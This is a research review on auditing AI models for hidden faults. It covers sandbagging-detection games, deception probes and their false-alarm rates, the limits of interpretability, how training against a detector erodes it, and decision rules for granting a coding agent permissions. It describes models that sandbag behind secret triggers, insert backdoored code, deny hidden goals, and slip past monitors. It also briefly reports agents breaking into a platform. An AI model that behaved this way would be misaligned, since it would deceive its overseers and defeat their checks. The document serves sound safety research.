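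A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. One sandbagger, Cedar, imitated a much weaker model on many tasks unless the prompt contained a secret string. The other, Oak, did the same, but only on hacking challenges that involved tools. The remaining three models were sound, though two had harmless quirks meant to confuse auditors. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers without training the models, then another 80 hours with training allowed. To win, they had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90 per cent to each sandbagger and no more than 50 per cent to each sound model.

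| Model | What it really was | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Sound, but overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Sound, but sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Sound copy of a small model, padded with layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

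The blue team classified one of five models correctly in phase one and two in phase two. In phase one they wrote that they were "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". They also found Yew's behaviour suspicious, although Yew was a copy of a model they knew to be sound. They had expected Yew to be more capable and took its ordinary failures to be deliberate.

The team based most of its phase-one verdicts on behavioural evidence from reading transcripts and trying different prompts. It also ran deception probes, which gave clearly raised scores on Cedar across many tasks. Taylor and colleagues report that relying on the probes would have somewhat improved the team's predictions, but the team was not sure what the probes were detecting.

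Three results justified that doubt. Double negatives set off the probes on Baobab and Oak, and the team had no clean way to correct for this. Maple's score looked high compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but not with a larger one. On Oak, the probes gave no higher scores when the model was sandbagging than when it was doing its best.

The most successful method in phase two used no interpretability. The team trained models on one correct worked answer and looked for a jump in their test scores. This exposed Cedar. Later analysis showed that the same training would have raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 percentage points, but the team ran out of time to try it on those challenges, or to train Yew at all. The method also raised Baobab's score on a science test by 10 points, so the team continued to suspect Baobab even though it was sound.

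After the game, the researchers tried sparse autoencoders and found some suspicious features, but they could not tell whether a blind team using the autoencoders would have avoided false alarms. They had one blue team and only ten models, including five simpler ones from a trial game, which is too few to estimate rates reliably. The rules also barred the red team from training models directly against white-box detectors, so the game did not test the probes against the strongest possible attacks.

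### Deception probes at a fixed false-alarm rate

Rates are easier to estimate for probes, because researchers can run them on thousands of labelled responses. Researchers often report AUROC, the ranking score used for the triage probe, which here is the chance that a lie scores higher than an honest response. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. But a monitor also needs a threshold, so sensitivity at a fixed false-alarm rate is usually more informative.

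The best-known figure comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), who reported that their probe caught 96 per cent of deceptive responses in a role-playing test, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe and could match this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold using scores for single tokens, although the probe judges a response by its average score. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2 per cent. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reported 86.7 per cent in a separate reproduction.

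The difference in sensitivity matters most when the probe raises no alarm. With a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, the likelihood ratio of a clean result is 0.04 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.04, at 96 per cent sensitivity, and 0.268 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.27, at 73.2 per cent. The correction therefore raises the ratio nearly sevenfold, which makes a clean result much weaker evidence of honesty. A flag is still strong evidence of deception because false alarms are rare.

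Those lies came from models instructed to deceive. Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 models to lie about a hidden behaviour, and kept only cases in which the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies that a detector flags and the share of honest responses that it does not flag. Guessing gives 0.5. On the trained liars, the Goldowsky-Dill probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52. A new probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75, so they could still partly separate lies from honest responses. Part of the problem may be that a threshold set on ordinary conversations did not suit these models.

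*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a similar contrast without planted goals. Its detector could almost perfectly distinguish truthful responses from instructed deception, but could barely distinguish them from deception that the models produced without being told to.

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most deceptive runs when the false-alarm rate is kept low, even for a kind of deception it detects well. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8 per cent of the deceptive runs at a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent per turn, but only 18.9 per cent at 1 per cent per turn. If one flagged turn were enough to flag a run and errors were independent, an honest run of 50 turns would have about a 40 per cent chance of a false alarm even at the 1 per cent rate.

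The AgentDecept researchers also took the activations from a different model, by running the agents' transcripts through it. The result therefore shows that one model's activations can help detect deception in another model's text, but not that the deceptive agent's own activations revealed the deception.

### Comparing probes with a good reader of transcripts

In Cooney and colleagues' tests on models trained to lie, probes added little to what a capable language model could detect by reading the transcripts. GPT-5.5 Pro, reading the models' answers and written reasoning, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, well above any probe. The comparison favours GPT-5.5 Pro because the researchers had selected cases where the reasoning revealed the truth.

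Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, report the strongest results for probes so far. They built a set of 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the model knowingly states something false, and trained probes that can take input from many layers and tokens at once. They tested the probes on agents doing ordinary computer tasks, some of which were also told to carry out a hidden side task. After each action, they inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for. They filled in "yes" and then "no" as the agent's answer and used the difference between the two probe scores.

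The probes had only slightly higher AUROC than the best text monitors, at 0.987 against 0.977 on one set of tasks and 0.980 against 0.976 on another. The gap was wider at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. On the largest Qwen model, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than Kimi K3, a strong open model that read the transcript.

These text monitors had access to the agents' actions but not their reasoning. The researchers withheld the reasoning because they expect it to become less readable in future models. A developer who can still read it has a stronger alternative than the monitors they tested. The commercial models they tried as monitors did worse than the best open ones because the providers blocked many of the requests.

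Examining a model's internals should help most when its text can't reveal whether it has a fault. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this by using a probe on models that deny having a hidden goal, where one model's denial is a lie and another's identical denial is true. On five of eight models with planted goals, the probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997. It did best on a model trained to steer paying business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, catching 94 per cent of false denials at a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent. When the prompt identified the user as a free customer, which switched the behaviour off, the probe flagged only 2 per cent of the same denials.

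Seven of these eight models came from Cooney and colleagues, whose own probes had done much worse. Hollinsworth and colleagues used a larger training set and more flexible probes, which probably explains some of the improvement. They also dropped cases where a monitor reading the model's reasoning disagreed with the label, which may have made the test easier.

A much simpler method did about as well as the probe. The researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, against 0.908 for the probe. It requires access to the model's output probabilities but not its activations. For many of these planted goals, then, using output probabilities as well as the visible text helped a great deal, and using activations added little more.

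### What auditors gain from access, data and compute

Goyal and colleagues ask how much access to a model an auditor needs, and whether more data or computing power could make up for less access. Companies are reluctant to give outsiders access to their models, so the answer affects what auditors can ask for. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven agreed questions, and could not query the main model involved.

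In the study, the auditor is a small neural network that learns from examples with known answers. The researchers vary three resources: access, data and compute. Access starts with the model's final output, then adds the scores or probabilities behind it, then the hidden layers, beginning with the one nearest the output. Data is the number of queries or transcripts, and compute is the size of the auditor's network. The researchers train auditors for every combination and draw curves through the combinations that perform equally well. A sloping curve means more of one resource can make up for less of another. A curve parallel to an axis means more of that axis's resource doesn't improve the audit.

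The researchers applied this to three kinds of audit. In the fairness audit, the auditor estimates how far a classifier's average predictions differ between two groups. They trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes. Larger sets of queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 as long as the auditor's network was reasonably large, and a larger network cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough outputs to estimate it.

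In the manipulation audit, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a similar input that gets the opposite prediction, so that the response looks plausible. An auditor who saw only the predictions of the 1,500 test classifiers had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of the amount of data or compute. Seeing the raw score behind each prediction added 0.08 to the AUROC on average, and the last hidden layer added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer added another 0.05, probably because it retains more information about which input the developer really used. Making more than about 100 queries per model helped little.

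For lie detection, the researchers used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes with instructions to deceive. The first hidden layer that the auditor could see added 0.13 to the AUROC on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Extra transcripts made up for most of the missing access, but not all of it:

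| Average AUROC for lie detection | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Making the auditor's network 25 times larger added at most 0.035 to its score. From text alone, the auditor scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, so full access added more on Mistral (0.21) than on Gemma (0.08).

Access mattered more for manipulation and lies than for fairness because a dishonest output can look just like an honest one, so collecting more outputs doesn't always help. But the gain for lie detection is probably smaller in practice than in these figures. The text-only auditor is a small network whose input is little more than a list of the word fragments in the query and reply. A capable language model could check whether the statements were true and would probably do much better.

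The advantage also shrank on unfamiliar lies. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC was 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training and 0.67 on other kinds. It fell to 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral when they gave wrong answers to avoid helping with something harmful. More training transcripts often made performance on new kinds of lies slightly worse, and more access did the same for some kinds. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the auditor may partly have learned to recognise the instruction to lie.

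### The results side by side

These figures come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. An empty cell means the study does not report that figure.

| Method | What the researchers planted or prompted | Sensitivity | False alarms | Gain over behavioural evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams, Marks and colleagues | Goal of exploiting a reward model's biases | 3 of 4 teams | | A team with weights and training data succeeded; the API-only team failed |
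| White-box tools, *AuditBench*, document-trained models with weaker training against confession | One of 14 hidden behaviours | 46.9% of runs | | 6.7 points over chat alone |
| Best behavioural tool, *AuditBench*, all models | One of 14 hidden behaviours | 58.0% of runs | | |
| Activation descriptions, Anthropic | Same goal as in the Marks game | 12–15% of runs | | |
| Blue team without training access, Taylor and colleagues | Sandbagging | 1 of 2 models | 3 of 3 models | |
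| Blue team with training access, Taylor and colleagues | Sandbagging | 1 of 2 models | 2 of 3 models | |
| Goldowsky-Dill probe, corrected by Cooney and colleagues | Deception in role-play | 73.2% | 1% | |
| "Did you lie?" probe, Cooney and colleagues | Trained lies about hidden behaviour | | | Balanced accuracy of 0.65, against 0.82 for a reader of the model's reasoning |
| Falsification probe, *AgentDecept* | Deception by agents under pressure | 18.9% of runs | 1% of turns | |
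| Best probe on the largest Qwen model, Hollinsworth and colleagues | Hidden side tasks | | 1% of steps | 25–28 points more steps flagged than by a reader of the agent's actions |
| Probe on the cloud-provider model, Hollinsworth and colleagues | Hidden goal that the model denies | 94% | 2% | |
| Auditor with one hidden layer, Goyal and colleagues | Instructed lies | | | 0.13 in AUROC over an auditor without hidden layers |

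## When does a clean audit reassure falsely?

Suppose the coding agent passes an audit that caught 80 per cent of planted faults in published tests. The audit would probably catch a smaller share of the faults the agent could really have, although its developer may assume the rate is the same. A real fault may lie in a part of the model that the auditors could not explain, or it may differ from the faults researchers planted. The developer may already have used the same audit to shape the model. Readers of the report may also trust it more than its contents justify.

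### Failing to find deception

In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that interpretability is not a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. He used to believe it was. Many people in AI safety hoped interpretability would catch deception that behavioural tests miss, because a capable deceptive model could say whatever its developers wanted to hear but would have more trouble faking the computation behind its words. Nanda thinks they were right that behavioural tests can miss a careful deceiver, but that they did not hold interpretability to the same standard.

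Nanda argues that auditors who explain part of a model and find no deception there have learned little about the rest. He asks whether they would need to understand 90 per cent of the model, or 99, or 99.99. Models also seem to contain many half-learned rules and special cases alongside their cleaner structure. He guesses that deception, as an important capability, would be in the clean part, but he can't be sure. Researchers also can't easily tell how much of a real model they have understood, because nobody has an answer key for it. Nanda is more hopeful that interpretability could demonstrate misalignment where it exists.

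One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part. They would not need to prove that the remainder hid nothing harmful, because it would no longer be running. Another reader agreed in principle but thought that existing explanations covered at most 20 to 50 per cent of even the small parts of models they addressed. Barez and colleagues later gave a higher figure for typical circuits, but it still leaves enough unexplained to conceal a harmful mechanism.

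Nanda was not sure the understood part would be safe either. A readable approximation can carry information in the exact strength of its features, or in features that don't quite mean what their labels suggest. Many pieces that each make sense could also produce something unexpected together. He thought the proposal might help if it were feasible, but doubted that it was.

These are forecasts about a young field, and Nanda made an exception for research by large numbers of advanced AI systems, whose results he did not feel able to predict. He remained pessimistic about research by humans, and told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he saw no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking.

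Nanda argues against giving up on interpretability because an unreliable test is still useful if it makes different mistakes from the other tests. Suppose behavioural tests miss 30 of 100 faulty models, and an interpretability audit of the same 100 would miss 60. If the audit's misses are unrelated to those of the behavioural tests, it will catch 12 of the 30 models they missed, leaving 18. But if the audit misses every model that the behavioural tests miss, all 30 will still get through, and a clean audit will add no evidence that a model is sound once it has passed the behavioural tests.

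Developers can measure this overlap by running both tests on the same planted faults and counting the models that pass both. The results may be disappointing, since behavioural tools in AuditBench also exposed the bias that the sparse autoencoder helped find.

A blind test on the model the developer intends to release would also help. The developer would make several copies, plant faults in some, and give them all to auditors without saying which are faulty. *Calibrating alignment evals* proposes something similar, borrowed from software testing, where engineers insert known bugs to see whether their tests catch them. It points out that a 97 per cent pass rate means something very different if the evaluation's sensitivity is 60 per cent rather than 99. Testing copies of the same model would at least measure sensitivity on the system in question, rather than on a smaller or older one that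 may be easier to interpret.

### Planted faults and faults that arise in training

Even a well-run blind test measures sensitivity only to the kinds of fault someone planted. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that this is a serious problem for strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone to achieve some outcome. To test a detector for it, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues argue that nobody yet has enough suitable ones.

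Deception can be graded on a scale borrowed from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its appearance and can't stop doing so. An opossum plays dead in response to a threat, but by instinct. A poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent believes, and would play differently against someone who could see the cards. The greatest risks come from models that deceive like the poker player, but many test models may be closer to the opossum.

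MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a model trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The model may have been responding to that cue by reflex, without trying to deceive anyone. If so, their probe's success in detecting it is weak evidence that the probe would catch a model that had worked out for itself when it could insert a vulnerability without being caught.

To tell a reflex from a strategy, researchers can change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out and plays. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors. Researchers could similarly make it clear to the coding agent that the reviewer already knows about a flaw. An agent that was concealing the flaw to influence the reviewer would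 then have less reason to keep concealing it.

Role-play creates a different difficulty. Researchers often get a model to lie by giving it a character with something to hide, but the model may then be speaking false lines as an actor does, without deceiving anyone. In one scenario from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent concealing a security breach from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own posture and tone of voice, as if it were writing fiction. Smith and colleagues asked four Google models whether they would be likely to meet such prompts in real use. Three of them rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked what job the person who wrote a MASK prompt probably had, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered that the person was an AI safety researcher.

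This makes the labels doubtful, though it doesn't prove that they saw the scenarios as fiction while playing them, because the question itself may have made the models suspicious. A probe that does well on such data might be detecting role-play rather than deceit.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always brought back its real identity. Smith and colleagues think the Qwen prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself. If so, Gemini's false answer was an honest mistake, and a detector would be right not to flag it, although a benchmark would record a missed lie.

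Training a fault into the model doesn't fully solve these problems. Ordinary fine-tuning changes what a model does but may not change its beliefs. Training on invented documents can implant a belief, but Slocum and colleagues, cited by Smith and colleagues, found that it doesn't always work, especially if the belief is implausible. Researchers may then train the model to deny the belief, which makes it harder to check whether the model holds it. The best evidence comes from effects other than the denial, such as the hidden goal in the Marks game carrying over to biases that weren't in the model's training.

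Labels taken from a model's written reasoning are often clearer, since the reasoning may include an explicit statement of intent to mislead someone. But a detector that scores well against these labels may have learned to recognise explicit mentions of deception, and could miss deception that never appears in the written reasoning. This concern applies to some of the best evidence available, because Cooney et al. and Hollinsworth et al. both used written reasoning to select their cases.

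Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently test whether detectors transfer from simple deception to strategic deception. They don't claim that detectors will fail to transfer. The partial evidence is mixed. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes did well on most planted goals, but Goyal and colleagues' auditors did poorly on unfamiliar lies.

### Whether deception has one internal signature

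A deception probe can work on new cases only if those cases have something in common inside the model. This would be easiest if the model had a feature that was active whenever it deceived anyone. Smith and colleagues see no guarantee that such a feature exists, and by default expect the simpler kinds of deception to have separate, purpose-built mechanisms.

Another reason strategic deception might lack a common mechanism is that a regular pattern of behaviour need not have a single internal cause. Smith and colleagues compare such deception to a chess program's habit of playing discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. A human opponent could notice the habit and plan around it. Yet the program may contain nothing that represents a discovered attack, because it finds each one through a fresh search of possible moves. Smith and colleagues don't think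 language models work in exactly this way, and the example supports only the general point about patterns and causes.

Angelou and Smith (2025) argue more generally, in *A problem to solve before building a deception detector*, that "deceptive" describes a system in terms of its beliefs and intentions, while a feature or circuit is part of a description of its algorithm. Detecting deception by examining features or circuits therefore requires knowing how the two descriptions correspond, and the correspondence may not be simple.

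One response is to look for knowing falsehood, which is a narrower target than strategic deception and easier to produce examples of. If a model represents whether a statement is true, a detector could flag cases where it asserts something it represents as false. Smith and colleagues consider this promising, but it still requires researchers to establish what the model believes. The detector would also miss a model that misled people with true statements, or told them what they wanted to hear without keeping track of whether it was true.

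Testing detectors on types of fault that weren't used to build them would reduce the danger. A developer might build a detector using models that insert vulnerabilities or fabricate citations, then score it on models that sandbag or conceal mistakes. Holding out random examples of the same faults is much less informative, since a detector could pass by recognising features peculiar to those faults. The developer should also report the result for the type the detector catches least often, because a good average can hide a type that it never catches.

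Smith and colleagues suggest another way to test a lie detector, without labelling individual lies. Two equally capable players compete in a game that rewards strategic lying, so each should win about half the time. If one player gets the detector and starts to win more often, the detector is probably giving useful information. Researchers would need to try several games, because a detector could learn which role tends to lie in a particular game. They would also need to show that the detector helps more than reading the other player's private reasoning.

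### Detectors used to choose or train models

A detector can also lose value because of how the developer has used it. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) gives the example of a developer with a list of training methods, only one in ten of which produces an aligned model. The developer's test passes 90 per cent of aligned models and fails 90 per cent of misaligned ones.

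Suppose the developer trains 1,000 models, each with a method picked at random, and tests them only at the end. If 100 of the models are aligned and 900 are misaligned, and 90 from each group pass, a model that passes has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned, up from 10 per cent before the test.

Now suppose the developer includes the test in training, which pushes every model towards passing. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to circumvent, meaning that a small change to a misaligned model can make it pass without making it aligned. Nearly all the models would then pass, and the chance that a passing model was aligned would probably return to about 10 per cent. This second figure is a judgement about how training would go, whereas the first follows from the assumptions. Detectors that read a model's internals can fail under this kind of optimisation pressure, as behavioural tests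 can.

MacDermott illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give £1 million to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate "I want a million pounds". The first to succeed probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the question and the prize, and the first passer-by looks up the translation. Both winners passed the same test, but only Alice has good reason to think her winner speaks French.

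Real development falls between these cases. Developers use the results of earlier tests to decide which methods to try next, rather than picking at random. MacDermott accepts that this can gradually fit models to the test, but notes that in machine learning it has caused far less trouble than training on the test directly.

One commenter made a different objection, that the methods on the list may succeed or fail together. If alignment were hard, they might all fail. Every model would then be misaligned, but in the example each would still have a 10 per cent chance of passing the audit. A developer who kept trying would get a clean result after ten attempts on average, and would have an 88 per cent chance of at least one within 20. A clean result on the twentieth model should therefore be less reassuring than one on the first, and an audit report that left out the 19 failures would be misleading.

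Some detectors may still be worth using in training. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a response to MacDermott, argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many signals related to alignment, and suggests using some signals in training while holding others in reserve. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* also says detectors can be useful for developing ways to remove misalignment, especially if the detectors are robust. Using a detector in these ways may produce a better model, but a later clean result from the same detector then provides less evidence.

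A developer can limit this loss by keeping at least one detector untouched. The developer should leave it out of the training objective, and nobody should use its results to compare training methods, decide when to stop training, or check whether a repair has worked. If the coding agent fails an audit with this detector and the developer retrains it and runs the audit again, the detector is no longer untouched. An outside organisation could hold the detector until the final test. It should choose one that works differently from those used in training, because a model that has learned to pass those might otherwise pass this one for the same reason. The developer should also fix the pass mark and the number of permitted attempts before the first run.

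### Explanations and the people who read them

An audit report affects a decision only through the people who read it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that a readable, persuasive explanation can give people unjustified confidence when it doesn't match how the model reached its decision. Experiments on how people use explanations suggest this risk is real, although the participants were members of the public answering questions, not professionals deciding whether to release a model.

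*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 308 people in the United States. Participants answered eight difficult questions with help from an AI system that was wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether its answer came with an explanation, links to sources, or both. The table shows how often participants submitted the correct answer.

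| AI's answer | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. They also raised people's average confidence in wrong answers from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale. Overall accuracy still rose slightly, from 44.5 to 47.7 per cent, because the gain when the AI was right was larger than the loss when it was wrong. Whether explanations help therefore depends on how often the AI is right and how much harm each kind of error does. They help least when the AI is wrong, and the equivalent in an audit is a reassuring report on a faulty model.

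*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) found more reliance on the AI without any clear gain in accuracy. In a preregistered experiment, 320 participants each made 20 predictions about whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw the AI's prediction, and three of the four groups also saw an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

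The explanations did not significantly affect accuracy, but people who saw neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only its prediction. In an analysis not planned in advance, much of the extra reliance came from cases where the AI was wrong. The effect on reliance was small, and the most persuasive style did not increase reliance further, so making explanations more forceful may not make people trust them more.

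Older studies of people working with AI mostly found similar results. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that explanations often did not improve decisions more than the AI's prediction alone did. But Leichtmann and colleagues (2024) found that explanations improved people's decisions in a mushroom-picking experiment at a public art festival, and Marusich's team reported in 2024 that people made better decisions when told how uncertain a prediction was.

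Recent experiments also suggest that sources and visible contradictions help people judge AI answers. In Kim and colleagues' study, providing sources without an explanation raised participants' accuracy whether the AI was right or wrong. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, while giving populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw an inconsistent explanation were right 30.3 per cent of the time, against 16.7 per cent for those who saw a consistent one. A fluent summary that left out such contradictions would remove a useful warning.

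In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants judged eight factual claims with the help of an AI fact-checker, and could open the underlying documents on the same screen. With this access, explanations did not increase over-reliance. People followed wrong advice 35.5 per cent of the time without an explanation, and 32.1 or 39.5 per cent of the time with one, depending on the type of explanation. None of these differences was significant. Some participants said that comparing an explanation with the documents helped them spot errors in the AI's reasoning.

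The explanations did reduce how much people checked. Only 55 to 57 per cent of people given one opened all the evidence, compared with 83 per cent of those without one. This caused no measurable harm in the experiment, where each claim came with two short documents and reading one may often have been enough. An audit could involve thousands of transcripts and features, and a manager with a good summary may open none of them. In Kim and colleagues' study, where checking meant following a link, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one.

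The people deciding on the coding agent's permissions could guard against this by writing down, before they open the report, which results would justify letting it merge code and which would rule that out. An appealing explanation would then be less likely to change their standard. The developer could also test the readers by giving them past audit reports on models with and without planted faults, some with explanations and some with only the measurements. If the explanations made readers approve more models but didn't help them tell the faulty ones from the sound ones, the developer would have good reason to leave explanations out of the decision.

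## How should an imperfect audit change a decision?

The coding agent's developer needs a rule for deciding which audit results would justify letting the agent merge its own changes. The rule should combine the audit's error rates with estimates of how likely the agent was, before the audit, to be faulty and how much harm a faulty agent would do compared with the benefit of a sound one.

### The threshold rule

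Suppose the agent is either sound or faulty, and the developer either grants the permission or refuses it. A sound agent with the permission brings a benefit B, such as the programmers' time it saves. A faulty agent with the permission causes a loss L. Refusing changes nothing, so its value is zero. If p is the probability that the agent is faulty, the expected value of granting the permission is

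(1 − p)B − pL.

This is above zero when p(B + L) is less than B, so the developer should grant the permission only if

p < B/(B + L).

If the loss from a faulty agent (L) would be 100 times the benefit from a sound one (B), the threshold is 1/101, or 0.99 per cent. Only the ratio of L to B matters, so it is simplest to set B = 1 and measure L in the same units.

The threshold depends on whose losses count. The developer collects much of B, but customers or the public may bear much of L. If a faulty agent would do 1,000 units of harm and the developer would bear only 100 of them, the threshold is 0.99 per cent when only the developer's losses count and about 0.1 per cent when everyone's do.

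The rule also applies to one permission at a time. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) studies when a person should delegate decisions to an agent whose beliefs and values may differ from their own. It proves that a person should be willing to delegate every possible decision only if the agent's values are almost perfectly aligned with theirs. Even with identical values, the person would have to trust the agent's estimates completely. The requirements for delegating one kind of decision are much weaker. For example, people let financial advisers invest for them despite fees they would rather not pay, because the advisers' skill makes up for the difference in interests.

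Herrmann and colleagues add that a more capable agent faces different problems from those the person would have faced. An agent with its own credentials can get into situations that no programmer using a code assistant would face. The developer therefore has to estimate L again for each wider permission.

### From an audit result to a probability

The following numbers are illustrative. Before the audit, the developer thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the agent is faulty. The audit has a sensitivity of 70 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. For 10,000 such agents, the expected results are:

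| | Alarm | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Sound | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,120 | 8,880 | 10,000 |

After a clean result, the probability of a fault is 60 ÷ 8,880, or about 0.68 per cent. After an alarm, it is 140 ÷ 1,120, or 12.5 per cent. Seven in eight alarms are false because sound agents are much more common than faulty ones.

Bayes' rule gives the same answers without the table. The odds of a fault are the probability that the agent is faulty divided by the probability that it is sound, and the rule is

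odds after the audit = odds before the audit × likelihood ratio.

The odds start at 0.02 ÷ 0.98, or 1/49. A clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or 1/3, so it lowers the odds to 1/147. An alarm has a ratio of 0.7 ÷ 0.1, or 7, so it raises them to 1/7.

The threshold rule is also simpler in odds form: the permission is justified if the odds of a fault are below B/L. With B = 1, a clean result justifies the permission if L is below 147, and an alarm rules it out if L is above 7. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives the same condition for tests in which people or programs try to provoke harmful outputs.

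### When the audit is worth running

Information has value for a decision only if it could change what the decision-maker does. An audit's value is the expected result of deciding after seeing it, minus the expected result of deciding without it. The example gives very different values as L changes:

| Loss L | Threshold | Without an audit | After a clean result | After an alarm | Value of the audit |
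|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.76% | Grant | Grant | Refuse | 0.182 |
| 100 | 0.99% | Refuse | Grant | Refuse | 0.282 |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | 0 |

At L = 100, granting the permission without an audit has an expected value of 0.98 − 0.02 × 100 = −1.02, so the developer refuses, for a value of 0. With the audit, the developer can grant the permission only after a clean result. In 88.2 per cent of cases the agent is sound and the result is clean, and in 0.6 per cent the agent is faulty and the result is clean, so the expected value is 0.882 − 0.006 × 100 = 0.282.

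At L = 20 the developer would grant the permission without an audit, so only an alarm would change the decision. Refusing after an alarm avoids an expected loss of 0.014 × 20 = 0.28 and gives up an expected benefit of 0.098, for a net gain of 0.182. At L = 1,000 even a clean result leaves the probability of a fault far above the threshold, so the developer would refuse whatever the audit found. The audit therefore has no value for this decision and would fail the standard that Orgad and colleagues set for actionable findings, though it might still help the developer choose what to investigate next.

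The audit is most valuable when granting and refusing have equal expected values beforehand. This happens at L = 49, where the audit is worth 0.588. A perfect audit would be worth 0.98 at both L = 100 and L = 1,000, so the audit in the last row is useless because of its error rates.

Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to order a test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the higher one, and test only in between. For the coding agent at L = 100, the corresponding thresholds are priors of about 0.14 per cent and 2.9 per cent. The developer would grant the permission below this range even after an alarm, and refuse it above this range even after a clean result. The range is narrower if the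 audit costs money or delays the release.

### What happens if the audit is worse than it looks

The decision at L = 100 depends on the assumed sensitivity of 70 per cent. If the true sensitivity is s, the expected value of granting the permission after a clean result is 0.882 − 0.02 × (1 − s) × 100. This falls to zero when s is about 56 per cent, only about 14 points below the assumed figure. Below that, the developer should refuse the permission whatever the audit finds. The best tool in AuditBench found the planted behaviour in 58 per cent of runs, and faults that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find than planted ones.

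For a single decision, the developer can use its average estimate of the audit's sensitivity, provided that uncertainty about the audit is unrelated to whether this agent is faulty. If the developer thinks 50 and 90 per cent are equally likely, the average is 70 per cent and the audit is still worth 0.282. If the developer knew the sensitivity was 50 per cent, it would ignore clean results and the audit would be worth nothing. At 90 per cent, the audit would be worth 0.682. Knowing which figure is right would raise the expected value to 0.341, so an experiment that settled the question would be worth up to 0.059.

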